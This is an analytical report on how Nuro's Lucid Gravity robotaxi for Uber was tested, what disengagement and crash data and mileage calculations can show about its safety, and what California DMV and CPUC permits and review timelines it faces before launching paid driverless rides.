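Nuro opened its own closed course in Las Vegas in 2021, where it tests new driving behavior before using it on public roads. According to Nuro (2025), crews there can rearrange intersections and traffic lights. They use moving platforms and fixed obstacles to stage pedestrians stepping out from hiding at night, erratic cyclists, signal outages and sudden merges. Faisal reports that the Gravity's driverless runs there included encounters with pedestrians and other road users who violated the right of way.

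A track test uses real sensors, brakes and tires, so it can catch errors that a simulator would miss. Taking out the safety driver also tests whether the car and remote staff can handle problems that a driver could make up for unnoticed, such as a warning that never sounds or a door that won't lock. Waabi's *From Closed Course to Public Roads* describes what the company, which develops self-driving trucks, had to build before its own driverless runs on a closed course: backup systems in the vehicle, software to monitor faults, and a way to manage trips remotely. Nuro's runs probably tested similar equipment on the Gravity.

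But staged runs are bound to cover only a small share of the situations a car meets on the road. A car that fails one run in twenty on average still has a 36% chance of passing twenty in a row. Nuro hasn't said how many runs it staged or how many the car failed. Track tests also can't measure how often dangerous situations occur on the road, because the crew decides when to stage them. And Las Vegas is in a desert, so testing there offers little chance to encounter the rain and fog of the Bay Area.

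### Almost a year with safety drivers

The supervised driving in the Bay Area and Houston, which Faisal says went on around the clock, is the best evidence of how the robotaxi handles ordinary traffic. The traffic is unscripted, so the cars encounter jaywalkers, double-parked vans and confusing lane markings as often as they occur on those roads.

The weakness of this evidence is that a safety driver was part of the system. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, nobody knows for certain whether the car would have stopped. Engineers can replay the recording in a simulator without the driver's intervention, but the answer then depends on the simulator again. A near miss may also look like a success if the driver didn't react and it didn't register in any of Nuro's metrics.

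The value of the year of testing also depends on how far the cars drove, which the companies haven't published. Nuro's engineering fleet of about a hundred cars would cover about 22 million miles in a year if it drove nonstop at 25 mph, far more than test cars manage in practice. In the twelve months before the Gravity tests, Nuro's whole California test program covered less than 160,000 miles. The Gravity's mileage could be near either end of that range, and the conclusions would be very different depending on which.

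Some of those miles are stronger evidence for the driverless tests than others. Gravitys with safety drivers may use highways in Texas, but highway miles show little about how well the car turns across a crosswalk in Mountain View. Miles driven before the upgrades that Kothari reported may also be weaker evidence, because a new camera or a retrained model can fix old mistakes and introduce new ones. Nuro's rules for changes are meant to deal with this, and Nuro would have to use its safety case to justify counting the old version's miles.

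### Employee rides

The supervised rides that Uber employees began taking in April are good for finding everyday problems, such as the car stopping on the wrong side of a busy road, braking too hard, or waiting at the wrong entrance. They are much less useful for predicting how people will behave alone in the car. If the Gravity stops for no visible reason, an employee can ask the safety driver why, while a paying passenger will have only the screen and a support line. Employees also know they are in a test and may be more patient than the public. GeekRadar noted that the November announcement included no data on riders' experience.

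The rides add almost nothing to the evidence about serious crashes. Even ten thousand rides of five miles each would make only 50,000 miles.

### Nuro's record of disengagements and crashes

California collects the number of disengagements, which seems to measure how much a car depends on its safety driver. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as the deactivation of autonomous mode when the system detects a failure in its technology, or when safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, the definition covers deactivation for safety reasons.

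The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compiled the latest figures in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

| Company and year | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

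Consumer Watchdog, which was also campaigning against an Uber ballot measure on liability, called it "frightening" that Uber would deploy robotaxis with Nuro after so little testing and such poor results. The figures in the table look bad, but they include no autonomous miles in the Gravity, the car that Uber will use. The reporting year ended on November 30, 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), and Nuro's Gravitys began driving themselves on public roads in December.

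Disengagement data is also a poor basis for ranking companies. The California DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They exclude simulation, private roads, other states and driving under a deployment permit, so they omit Nuro's tests in Houston and Waymo's commercial service. Each company also decides what to count as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. If one company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt and another tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, the first will report more disengagements with the same software. A company can also improve its rate by repeatedly driving easy streets. Developers were already questioning the value of the data in 2020, when Claims Journal described it as the only standardized public measure of the technology in the US.

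Nuro's change from 2024 to 2025 is harder to dismiss than the differences between companies, because the definition of a disengagement probably varies less from year to year at Nuro than it does between companies. At its 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, but it had 244, which is too large a gap to be chance. Nuro may have tried newer software or harder routes, or told its drivers to be more careful, and the totals don't show which. At the 2025 rate, a hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would together have about 31 disengagements a day. Either most of the 2025 disengagements were minor, or the Gravity's software had to become much better before Nuro could take the driver out.

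The California DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with several narrower counts, including traffic violations, system failures, cars that get stuck, and hard braking. A braking event would count if the car slowed at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half of *g*, for at least half a second and lost at least 3 meters per second, or 7 mph, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. This count would depend less on the test driver's nerves than disengagement counts do, though a car can brake hard for a good reason. The DMV's 2026 reporting instructions already list braking events, collisions and miles traveled for companies testing with safety drivers.

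Nuro prefers to cite a crash statistic. Its safety page advertises autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident", and a job listing on Simplify, *SeniorStaff Systems Engineer*, gives the total as 1.7 million miles. NVIDIA had already reported more than 1 million in 2024, so Nuro must have driven most of these miles before the Gravity existed. The statistic also excludes crashes that Nuro attributes to someone else, including any that a better driver might have avoided.

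Companies have to report collisions to the DMV and certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regardless of who was at fault. This makes the reports a useful starting point. But *The AV Monthly Supercut*, a news roundup, points out that NHTSA doesn't adjust its totals for how far each fleet drove. A small fleet could have few crashes and still have a high crash rate.

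### How many miles would be enough

Deaths matter most, and they are so rare that road testing can hardly measure them. Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a rate of *R* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*Rn*). To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *R*, the car has to drive so far without a fatal crash that a car with rate *R* would have managed it with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

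*n = −ln(1 − C) / R*

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this method in 2016 with a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, treating each death as a separate crash for simplicity. The result is 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

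Newer death rates barely change these figures. NHTSA estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which gives 250 million miles and 11.4 years. Its estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.06, which gives 283 million miles and 12.9 years. For comparison, the California State Assembly counts 61.5 million miles for Waymo in the state from 2023 onward.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. A car twice as safe as the average driver would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by having none. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. This is why RAND wrote of "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes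 billions", a passage that Consumer Watchdog quotes against Nuro.

The national average may also be too lenient a benchmark. It includes rural highways and drunk drivers, while the Gravity drives without a human only on surface streets with speed limits of 45 mph or less. If sober drivers on those streets have half the national death rate, the required mileage doubles to 550 million miles.

### What companies rely on instead

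No company could meet this standard before its first driverless trip, so applying it would amount to a ban. Developers therefore rely on more frequent events, simulation, and small initial deployments.

More frequent events need far fewer miles. The rates below are the ones RAND used.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one (95% confidence) | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop |
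| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

Nuro's 1.7 million miles would just meet the lowest threshold, if "at-fault incident" means roughly the same as "reported crash". But safety drivers were on board for many of those miles, and most of the vehicles were other types, so the result is little evidence of how safe a driverless Gravity would be.

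A deeper problem with using crashes to predict deaths is that the ratio between the two may be different for software. Human drivers have about 170 reported crashes for every death, but many of those deaths happen because drivers speed, drink or fall asleep, and a robotaxi does none of these. A robotaxi might be rear-ended fairly often at low speed and hardly ever kill anyone. Or it might have very few crashes for years and then fail to recognize a person lying in the road. Injury rates are a better guide than crash rates because they exclude most minor collisions, but they could also miss a rare flaw like that.

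Zoox relies heavily on simulation, partly because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver couldn't have driven it in the usual way. The company calculates a total risk and then compares the prediction with real driving. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that 3 million miles gave the company "quite a high confidence" in the prediction. That confidence is reasonable for common events such as minor collisions, which happen often enough to check the model against. But average human drivers would cause only about 0.03 deaths in 3 million miles, so that distance can't justify the same confidence about deaths, and the estimate of them still depends on the model.

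Starting small is the strongest part of the reply. If Nuro ran 20 driverless Gravitys for ten hours a day at an average of 20 mph, they would drive about 500,000 miles by March 31, 2027, the end of the launch quarter. Human drivers would have about one reported crash in that distance. If the Gravity were ten times worse, Nuro should see about ten crashes and could stop the tests. Even then, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.05. A small fleet can therefore reveal a badly flawed car at fairly low risk to the public, which is a good argument for the November tests.

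Staged release is a weak argument for calling the car safer than a human driver, and it gets weaker as the fleet grows. Uber has committed to at least 35,000 Gravitys over six years. If each drove 200 miles a day, together they would cover 275 million miles in under six weeks. At the average human rate, three deaths would be expected over that distance. The companies would then have the data to measure the death rate, but only after the public had taken the risk. For staged release to work, each stage needs a limit on its size and a result that would stop the next one, and Nuro hasn't published either.

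### What the companies have not published

An outsider who wanted to check Nuro's decision would also need

- the safety case, or at least its main claims and assumptions
- the pass marks and results for the 40 validation categories
- the number of driverless runs in Las Vegas, and what went wrong in them
- the Gravity's supervised miles, disengagements and collisions, separately for each city and software version
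- the number of driverless cars and the miles they have driven since November 24
- how often the cars ask for remote assistance, and how often they get stuck

Nuro has a fair reason to hold back its full safety case, since some of it could help competitors or give away security details. That reason doesn't apply to mileage, and Nuro already has to count its California test miles for the DMV. A single figure for the Gravity would show whether its year of supervised driving covered a hundred thousand miles or several million.

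## The DMV permits for testing and deployment without a driver

The DMV issues three kinds of permit for self-driving cars. A drivered testing permit allows tests with a safety driver, and a driverless testing permit allows tests with nobody at the wheel. A deployment permit allows a company to offer its cars to the public and, as far as the DMV is concerned, to charge for them. The DMV adopted new rules for all three on April 28, 2026.

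The DMV calls the applicant a "manufacturer". In the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the term also covers a company that installs self-driving technology in someone else's vehicle, so Nuro can hold the permits for a car that Lucid builds.

### Testing with a safety driver

The applicant must show that it could pay $5 million in damages for injuries, deaths and damaged property, regardless of fleet size, through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. It must also have tested the cars under controlled conditions that resemble those on the intended roads, and it must give the DMV a description of its safety case. The company identifies each car by its identification number, license plate and software version.

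Safety drivers must have held a valid license for three years and have no more than one violation point. The DMV excludes anyone who was at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone, or who was convicted of drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. The company must train its safety drivers, including in how to recover from dangerous situations.

The application costs $3,600 for up to 10 cars and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each further batch, so applying for a fleet of a hundred cars would cost about $4,050. A company with this permit may test on any public road in the state, including San Francisco's streets and the freeways. The DMV lets members of the public ride along if nobody pays, though the CPUC has its own conditions for carrying passengers.

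### Testing without a driver

Before a company can apply for its first driverless permit, its cars must drive 50,000 miles autonomously with safety drivers, throughout the operational design domain. The company must report those miles, along with the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures. It must also certify that the cars meet Level 4 or 5, and keep its permit for testing with safety drivers.

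The car needs a communication link to remote staff, over a network with a backup, and the company must continuously monitor both the car and the link. Passengers must be able to talk to the staff. The company must explain what the car will do if the link fails and who will deal with a stopped car. Its safety case must also give the average and maximum delays between the car and its remote assistants. Nuro gave Senator Markey a single figure of 200 milliseconds.

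The plan for police and firefighters must explain, among other things, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to cut its electrical power, where to cut into the car to free a passenger, and how to tow it. The company must publish the plan and review it every year. At least ten business days before testing starts, the company must also tell local agencies where to find the plan.

The tests don't need the cities' approval, but cities get a written notice that gives the operational design domain, the public roads, the start date, the days and hours of testing, and the number and type of vehicles. The DMV gets a copy. Officials in Palo Alto and the other three cities may therefore know how many driverless Gravitys to expect, a number the companies haven't made public.

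### Deployment

To get its first deployment permit, a company with driverless cars must complete another 50,000 autonomous miles, this time under its driverless testing permit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires separate proof that the company can pay damages, a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, defenses against cyberattacks, and a process for keeping maps and software up to date. The requirements for the remote link and the first responder plan are much the same as for driverless testing.

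Cities get another notice, but this one doesn't have to state the number of vehicles. This is odd because a city would have more reason to care about the size of a commercial fleet than about a few test cars.

The DMV approves an application if the company has supplied everything required and the department is satisfied that the driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. The old test was whether the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". Neither test sets a maximum crash rate. Much of the application consists of the company's own certifications, signed under penalty of perjury, but the DMV can request more data and consult outside experts about the safety case.

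### What the 50,000-mile rule adds

The DMV opened its draft rules for comment in April 2025 and, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, revised them twice before adopting them. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) confirms that the final rules keep the draft's requirement of 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles. A company that already has a driverless testing permit or a deployment permit needs only 25,000 miles to change its terms.

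If each car drives 150 miles a day, the requirements take this long:

| Autonomous miles | 10 cars | 100 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000, to change an existing permit | 17 days | under 2 days |
| 50,000, for one phase | 33 days | 3 days |
| 100,000, for both phases | 67 days | 7 days |

Fifty thousand miles is a low requirement for a fleet the size of Nuro's, and it is weak evidence of safety. At the human crash rate that RAND used, average drivers would have about 0.1 reported crashes over that distance. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 39% chance of driving that far without a reported crash.

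The mileage rule is probably most useful for stopping companies that have barely tested or have tested only on a few easy streets, since the miles must cover the whole operational design domain. To identify a car that drives competently but crashes too often, the DMV will have to rely on the safety case and the other data in the application.

### Nuro's permit for the Gravity

Nuro's driverless testing permit dates from 2020, when it covered low-speed delivery vehicles. By March 2025 it covered two of Nuro's delivery robots, the R2 and the newer R3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). Nuro received permission for the Gravity in April 2026. The DMV's list of November 5, 2026 has the same terms that InsideEVs reported in May, so the DMV doesn't appear to have changed them before the driverless tests began.

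| List | Vehicle | Area | Top speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | R2 | Ten cities, including Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale | 25–35 mph |
| March 2025 | R3 | Los Altos, Menlo Park, Mountain View and Palo Alto | 45 mph |
| November 2026 | Gravity and R3 | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | 45 mph |

All of these entries allow driving day and night, on dry or wet pavement, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. The R2, which is no longer on the list, was permitted in ten cities, including Sunnyvale. Nuro therefore already had permission to run a driverless vehicle of some kind in each of the four cities where it now tests the Gravity.

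The current permit covers much more than those four cities. It includes San Jose, which was outside the R2 and R3 areas, and the suburbs along the Peninsula up to the San Francisco border. An empty Gravity could legally take surface streets from San Jose to Daly City, but it could not enter San Francisco.

The 45-mph limit effectively rules out the freeways, so a passenger going from Mountain View to Daly City would have a slow trip through one suburb after another. This is a bigger drawback for a taxi service than for a test program.

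Nuro can already test in San Francisco and on the freeways with a safety driver. To test there without one, it would need the DMV to change its permit. Under the new rules, the change would require a description of the safety case and 25,000 autonomous miles with safety drivers throughout the intended domain.

The DMV probably approved the Gravity under the old rules, because it granted the approval in April and didn't adopt the new rules until April 28. The old rules set no minimum mileage, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). So the permit doesn't show that the Gravity had driven 50,000 miles, or any other particular distance, though a fleet of 75 or more cars could have driven 50,000 miles within days.

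### Who else can test without a driver

Six companies hold driverless testing permits, according to California DMV (2026). Besides Nuro, they are Waymo, Zoox, WeRide, AutoMo and Tensor. The list gives the terms for four of them directly:

| Company | Area | Hours | Top speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoMo | Parts of San Francisco | Day and night | 35 mph |
| AutoMo | Part of Sunnyvale | 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. | 45 mph |
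| Nuro | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | Day and night | 45 mph |
| Tensor | San Jose | Day and night | 45 mph |
| WeRide | San Jose and Santa Clara | Daytime | 50 mph |

The DMV publishes the terms for Waymo and Zoox separately. By March 2025, Waymo could test in parts of Los Angeles County and all three counties on the San Francisco peninsula, at any speed and in any weather.

AutoMo's permit terms match those that Apollo, the self-driving business of the Chinese company Baidu, had in March 2025, and Tensor's match those of AutoX. These are probably the same permits under new names, so the list may contain fewer newcomers than it seems to.

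A driverless permit is fairly uncommon. As of October 23, 2026, the DMV allowed 26 companies to test with safety drivers, including Tesla, which has no driverless permit. A company with a permit may be running few cars or none. Nuro had driverless permission for the Gravity for about half a year before it announced driverless tests.

### Reports, emergency calls and police notices

The 2026 rules end California's disengagement reports. Companies must instead report miles driven, system failures and "vehicle immobilizations" for both testing and commercial service. They must report hard braking only for test vehicles. The old rules required crash reports to the DMV only for testing, but the new rules also require them from companies with deployment permits. Those companies would have to keep filing them even if the federal government dropped its own reporting requirement.

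An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue by itself, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company reports how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railroad tracks, and whether other cars in its fleet got stuck at the same time. Cities should learn much more from these reports than from a disengagement count.

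The definition doesn't seem to cover a Gravity that blocks a lane for ten minutes, gets advice from a remote assistant and then drives away by itself, even though the drivers behind it would hardly notice the difference from a stop that does count.

#### When police or firefighters call

Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to provide a free emergency phone line whenever their driverless cars are on the road. A remote worker who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The car must also have a voice link for nearby officials, with the same time limit. The remote staff must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or have it move as the official directs.

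The need for this became obvious during the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, when one emergency dispatcher who called Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly.

Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to send its cars an instruction to leave or avoid the area, though some may take longer to get out.

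The rules also distinguish between remote assistants, who advise the software, and remote drivers, who steer or brake the car themselves. A remote driver needs a DMV permit and roughly the same driving record as a safety driver, while an assistant needs training and a valid license. If Nuro's staff steer a stopped Gravity remotely in California, as some of the company's documents suggest they might, they will need to qualify as remote drivers.

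Both kinds of worker must be employees, contractors or "designees" of the manufacturer. So if Uber takes over remote assistance while Nuro keeps the permits, Nuro will have to formally authorize Uber's staff.

#### When the car breaks a traffic law

If a driverless Gravity runs a red light in Mountain View, a police officer can now issue Nuro a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The officer records the alleged violation, the license plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself, then leaves the notice with the car's registration papers.

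When an officer issues a notice about an incident, Nuro must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the incident as a clear danger to others. The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, steering and braking.

The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver who ran the same light would face a fine and, after enough violations, could lose their license. For now, the notices seem more useful as a record of bad driving than as a punishment. The officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report its own violation.

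The California State Assembly dates the notices from January 1, 2026, but the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives July 1. July 1 is more likely, because the DMV didn't adopt the form for the notices until April.

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could respond to repeated problems only by suspending or revoking a company's permit. Now it can also cut the company's fleet, service area or hours, restrict driving in bad weather, or require someone to be in the car. This makes action against a company more likely, since the DMV no longer has to choose between a shutdown and a voluntary agreement. If the driverless Gravitys caused problems in Palo Alto, the DMV could require Nuro to put safety drivers back in them while the rest of the test program continued.

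#### What applies to Nuro already

Some of the new rules took effect immediately and others in stages. The mileage minimums apply to permit applications, so Nuro doesn't have to requalify for the permit it already holds. It will have to submit its safety case when it renews the permit or asks to change the permit's terms.

Testing permits last two years, and an approved change restarts the term. If the term restarted when the DMV added the Gravity to Nuro's permit in April 2026, the permit will run until the end of April 2028. In that case, the DMV might not see a safety case for the driverless tests under the new rules until then. It would see one sooner if Nuro applied for a deployment permit.

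It is less clear whether the emergency duties apply to Nuro yet. The DMV requires a company to certify that it meets these duties when it applies for a permit, a renewal or a change, so Nuro may not have had to certify anything yet. But the duties come from a 2024 state law, and the Assembly describes them as applying to autonomous vehicles generally from July 1, so Nuro should expect the 30-second limit to apply now.

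### The missing deployment permit

Nuro already has a deployment permit, but it is not for the Gravity. The permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at 25 to 35 mph, and its terms on the November 2026 list are the same as in March 2025, before Nuro partnered with Lucid and Uber. Deployment permits don't expire, which is why Nuro still holds this one after changing its business.

Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*, which covered the April approval, reported that Nuro still needed DMV permission to deploy the Gravity and had not applied for it. The DMV had not granted that permission by November 5. The DMV lists only permits it has issued, so Nuro may have applied since the spring without the public knowing.

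Nuro's old deployment permit could make it much easier to get approval to deploy the Lucid. Under the new rules, a company that wants to add a vehicle model to a deployment permit applies for an amendment, which requires an updated safety case and 25,000 autonomous miles, driven with or without safety drivers. Nuro could therefore meet the mileage requirement with supervised driving alone, while a newcomer would need 50,000 driverless miles.

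The DMV can ask for more evidence than the minimum, and the Gravity seems like a good case for doing so. It may be reasonable to ask less of a company with an established permit, since the DMV already knows its operations, but Nuro earned its permit with slow delivery vehicles, which provide little evidence about a passenger car at 45 mph.

The review schedule is a tighter constraint than the mileage requirement. The DMV has 30 business days to check whether a deployment application is complete. For a driverless vehicle, it must also give public notice and wait at least 30 days before approving the application. If the DMV took all 30 business days and then published the notice, Nuro would have to apply by mid-January 2027 to get a decision by March 31, the end of the launch quarter. Any request for corrections would add time, and the CPUC must also give permission before passengers can pay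 for driverless rides.

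## The state permits for carrying passengers and charging fares

The DMV decides whether the Gravity may drive itself on public roads, and the CPUC decides whether a company may use it as a taxi. California law treats a robotaxi company as a charter-party carrier, a class that also includes limousine companies. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) quotes the legal definition, which covers everyone "engaged in the transportation of persons by motor vehicle for compensation". Matthew Baker is the commissioner leading the CPUC's current review of its robotaxi rules.

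The DMV handles cases where a Gravity brakes too late for a pedestrian, while the CPUC handles what happens to the passenger, for example when a stranger stands in front of the car and shouts at the person inside.

Uber already has CPUC permission to run its usual service, in which people drive their own cars, as a "transportation network company". Robotaxis don't belong to this category (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*), so Uber can't simply add the Gravity to its existing service.

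### The four permits

In May 2018 the CPUC created two pilot programs for unpaid rides, one with a safety driver and one without. In November 2020 its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* added two deployment programs that allow fares. The table follows the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, with Nuro's position added.

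| CPUC permit | Safety driver | Public passengers | Fares | DMV permit required | Nuro's position with the Gravity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivered Pilot (2018) | Yes | Yes | No | Testing with a driver | Has both permits |
| Driverless Pilot (2018) | No | Yes | No | Driverless testing | Has only the DMV permit |
| Drivered Deployment (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deployment | Has neither |
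| Driverless Deployment (2020) | No | Yes | Yes | Deployment | Has neither |

Deployment permits also allow strangers to share a ride, according to CPUC (2020). A law firm's chart in Mondaq's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* lists shared rides as not permitted in the pilots.

Nuro received its Drivered Pilot permit in May 2026. The permit lets Nuro carry members of the public only if the rides are free and a safety driver is on board. The companies could therefore have offered such rides since then, but so far they have carried only employees. Nuro said the permit made it one of five companies with both a DMV driverless testing permit and a CPUC Drivered Pilot permit, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*.

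As of early December, neither Nuro nor Uber appears to have announced an application for any of the other three permits. A Driverless Deployment application would become public because the CPUC lets anyone protest it. The CPUC promises in its *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* to update its online log within 30 days of a new filing, so a recent application might not appear there yet. Pilot applications don't go through this process, so Nuro could have one pending without outsiders knowing.

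#### What a driverless service has to plan for

Both driverless permits require a passenger safety plan. For Driverless Deployment, Huneycutt lists what it must cover:

- how the company will reduce the risks of riding without a driver
- what it will do about dangers inside or outside the car, such as hostile people
- how it will teach passengers about the car and its safety procedures
- how passengers will find the right car and get in and out safely
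- how they can reach staff during the ride and get a full answer in time
- how the company will handle comments and complaints
- how all of this will work for people with disabilities, including limited mobility or impaired vision

A company that wants to offer shared rides must also plan for assault and harassment between passengers.

Much of this replaces work that a taxi driver does routinely. For example, a driver can call out a blind passenger's name at the curb. Waymo instead lets riders sound the car's horn to find it. In the Uber service, most of the answers will depend on Uber's app and support staff, even if Nuro submits the plan.

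The CPUC also requires new applicants to attest to 30 days of operation, so that a fleet has some experience on California's roads before it carries passengers. Nuro has far more than 30 days of supervised driving. If the CPUC counts only driverless operation toward a driverless permit, and Nuro started that on November 24, Nuro could attest from December 24.

### Which company has to apply

The CPUC's permits depend on the DMV's. Nuro holds the DMV testing permits for the Gravity, so it also had to get the Drivered Pilot permit. By the same reading, Nuro will have to apply for the permits for the driverless service. Lucid only builds the car, so it needs none of these permits.

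Uber probably couldn't take Nuro's place by getting its own DMV permit, because it neither builds the car nor installs the driving system.

Under the CPUC's general rules for charter-party carriers, a carrier must own or lease every vehicle it uses. Nuro's permit therefore suits the test fleet, which Nuro owns, better than the commercial fleet, which Uber plans to own and operate. The CPUC has made exceptions for cars that belong to a carrier's parent company, but Uber is not Nuro's parent. The simplest solution might be for Uber to lease the cars to Nuro on paper and run them under Nuro's permit. The companies could also ask for a new kind of exemption.

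The CPUC may write clearer rules for partnerships between self-driving companies and other licensed carriers, a subject it listed when it opened its current rulemaking in August 2025 (CPUC, 2025). Baker's proposed decision doesn't cover these partnerships, so Nuro and Uber will probably have to fit their agreement into rules written for one company that does everything.

### Whether driverless employee rides need a permit

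The first driverless passengers will be employees riding for free. Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit doesn't cover rides without a safety driver, but the companies probably don't need another CPUC permit for these rides, because the legal definition of a carrier depends on compensation, whether or not the car has a driver.

The order of events supports this reading. Uber employees began taking supervised rides in April, and the CPUC granted the Drivered Pilot permit in May. If the CPUC had considered the April rides illegal, it would have had an obvious reason to withhold the permit.

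But not charging a fare can't by itself exempt a company from the CPUC's authority, because the pilot permits are specifically for free rides. The CPUC's authority may instead depend on whether the company is offering rides to the public or carrying staff as part of a test. Baker refers to "offering AV service to the public" when he explains why the CPUC has jurisdiction. By that standard, a company could carry an Uber engineer testing the pickup screen without a CPUC permit. It is less clear whether it could carry an employee's friend or a journalist.

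Compensation can take forms other than a fare. If Uber pays Nuro to develop the service, a critic could argue that Uber is paying for its employees' rides. The wording of the law doesn't rule out this argument, though it seems strained, since Uber would be paying for working software rather than for trips across Palo Alto.

A Driverless Pilot permit would remove the remaining doubt about employee rides, and Nuro will need one before it can offer free driverless rides to the public.

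### Whether the permits can arrive by March 31

For paid driverless rides, the DMV has to act first. The CPUC application must include a map and description of the operational design domain on the company's DMV deployment permit. Once Nuro has that permit for the Gravity, the CPUC process goes like this:

1. Nuro files an advice letter with its passenger safety plan. A first application is a "Tier 3" letter.
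2. Anyone can protest or respond within 20 days, and Nuro can reply.
3. CPUC staff review the letter, ask for more information if they need it, and draft a resolution.
4. The commissioners vote on the resolution.

A company that already has the permit can use a "Tier 2" letter to expand its service area or add a vehicle. Staff can approve the letter without a vote because they only have to check that the change fits rules the commission has already adopted.

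Waymo filed a Tier 2 letter on January 28, 2026 and supplemented it on May 15. Staff approved it on August 14, 198 days after the original filing. The Gravity announcement on November 24 came 127 days before March 31, 2027. To finish by that date, a review as long as Waymo's would have had to start by September 14, 2026.

Other reviews have taken from six weeks to eight months. The last column shows when Nuro would have to file to get approval on March 31 if its review took as long.

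| Request | Tier | Filed | Approved | Days | Nuro's filing date at this pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise's first permit | 3 | November 5, 2021 | June 2, 2022 | 209 | September 3, 2026 |
| Waymo's first permit | 3 | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 | August 2, 2026 |
| Waymo in Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 2 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 | February 17, 2027 |
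| Waymo in San Jose and nearby areas | 2 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 | February 5, 2027 |
| Waymo in more of the state, and a new vehicle | 2 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 | September 14, 2026 |

#### Why Waymo's 198 days may mislead

Waymo's 2026 request covered additional parts of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee protested it. Nuro will probably ask for much less at first, and an application for two suburban counties might attract less opposition.

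The protests probably don't explain most of the delay, though. Staff rejected them because they raised general policy objections. Waymo had replied to the protests by February 24, but staff didn't ask for more information until May 1, when they asked how Waymo kept unaccompanied children from riding and protected passengers during major disruptions. Nobody protested against Waymo's answers, and staff still took another 91 days to approve the request. Staff had approved the 2024 expansion in only 42 days, even though it also had opponents, who asked the full commission to overturn the approval.

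Nuro now knows that staff will ask about children and disruptions, so it could save some time by answering those questions in its first filing.

More importantly, Nuro is at a disadvantage because it needs its first Driverless Deployment permit, which requires a commission vote. Waymo already had one and needed only a staff decision. The robotaxi company Cruise waited 209 days for the first such permit, and Waymo waited 241 days for its own. Both were early cases, and the CPUC now has more experience. Waymo's application also included San Francisco, whose transport agencies had already tried to get the CPUC to reconsider the 2020 decision. A first application for quieter suburbs could go faster, but how much faster is not yet known.

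#### What the dates allow

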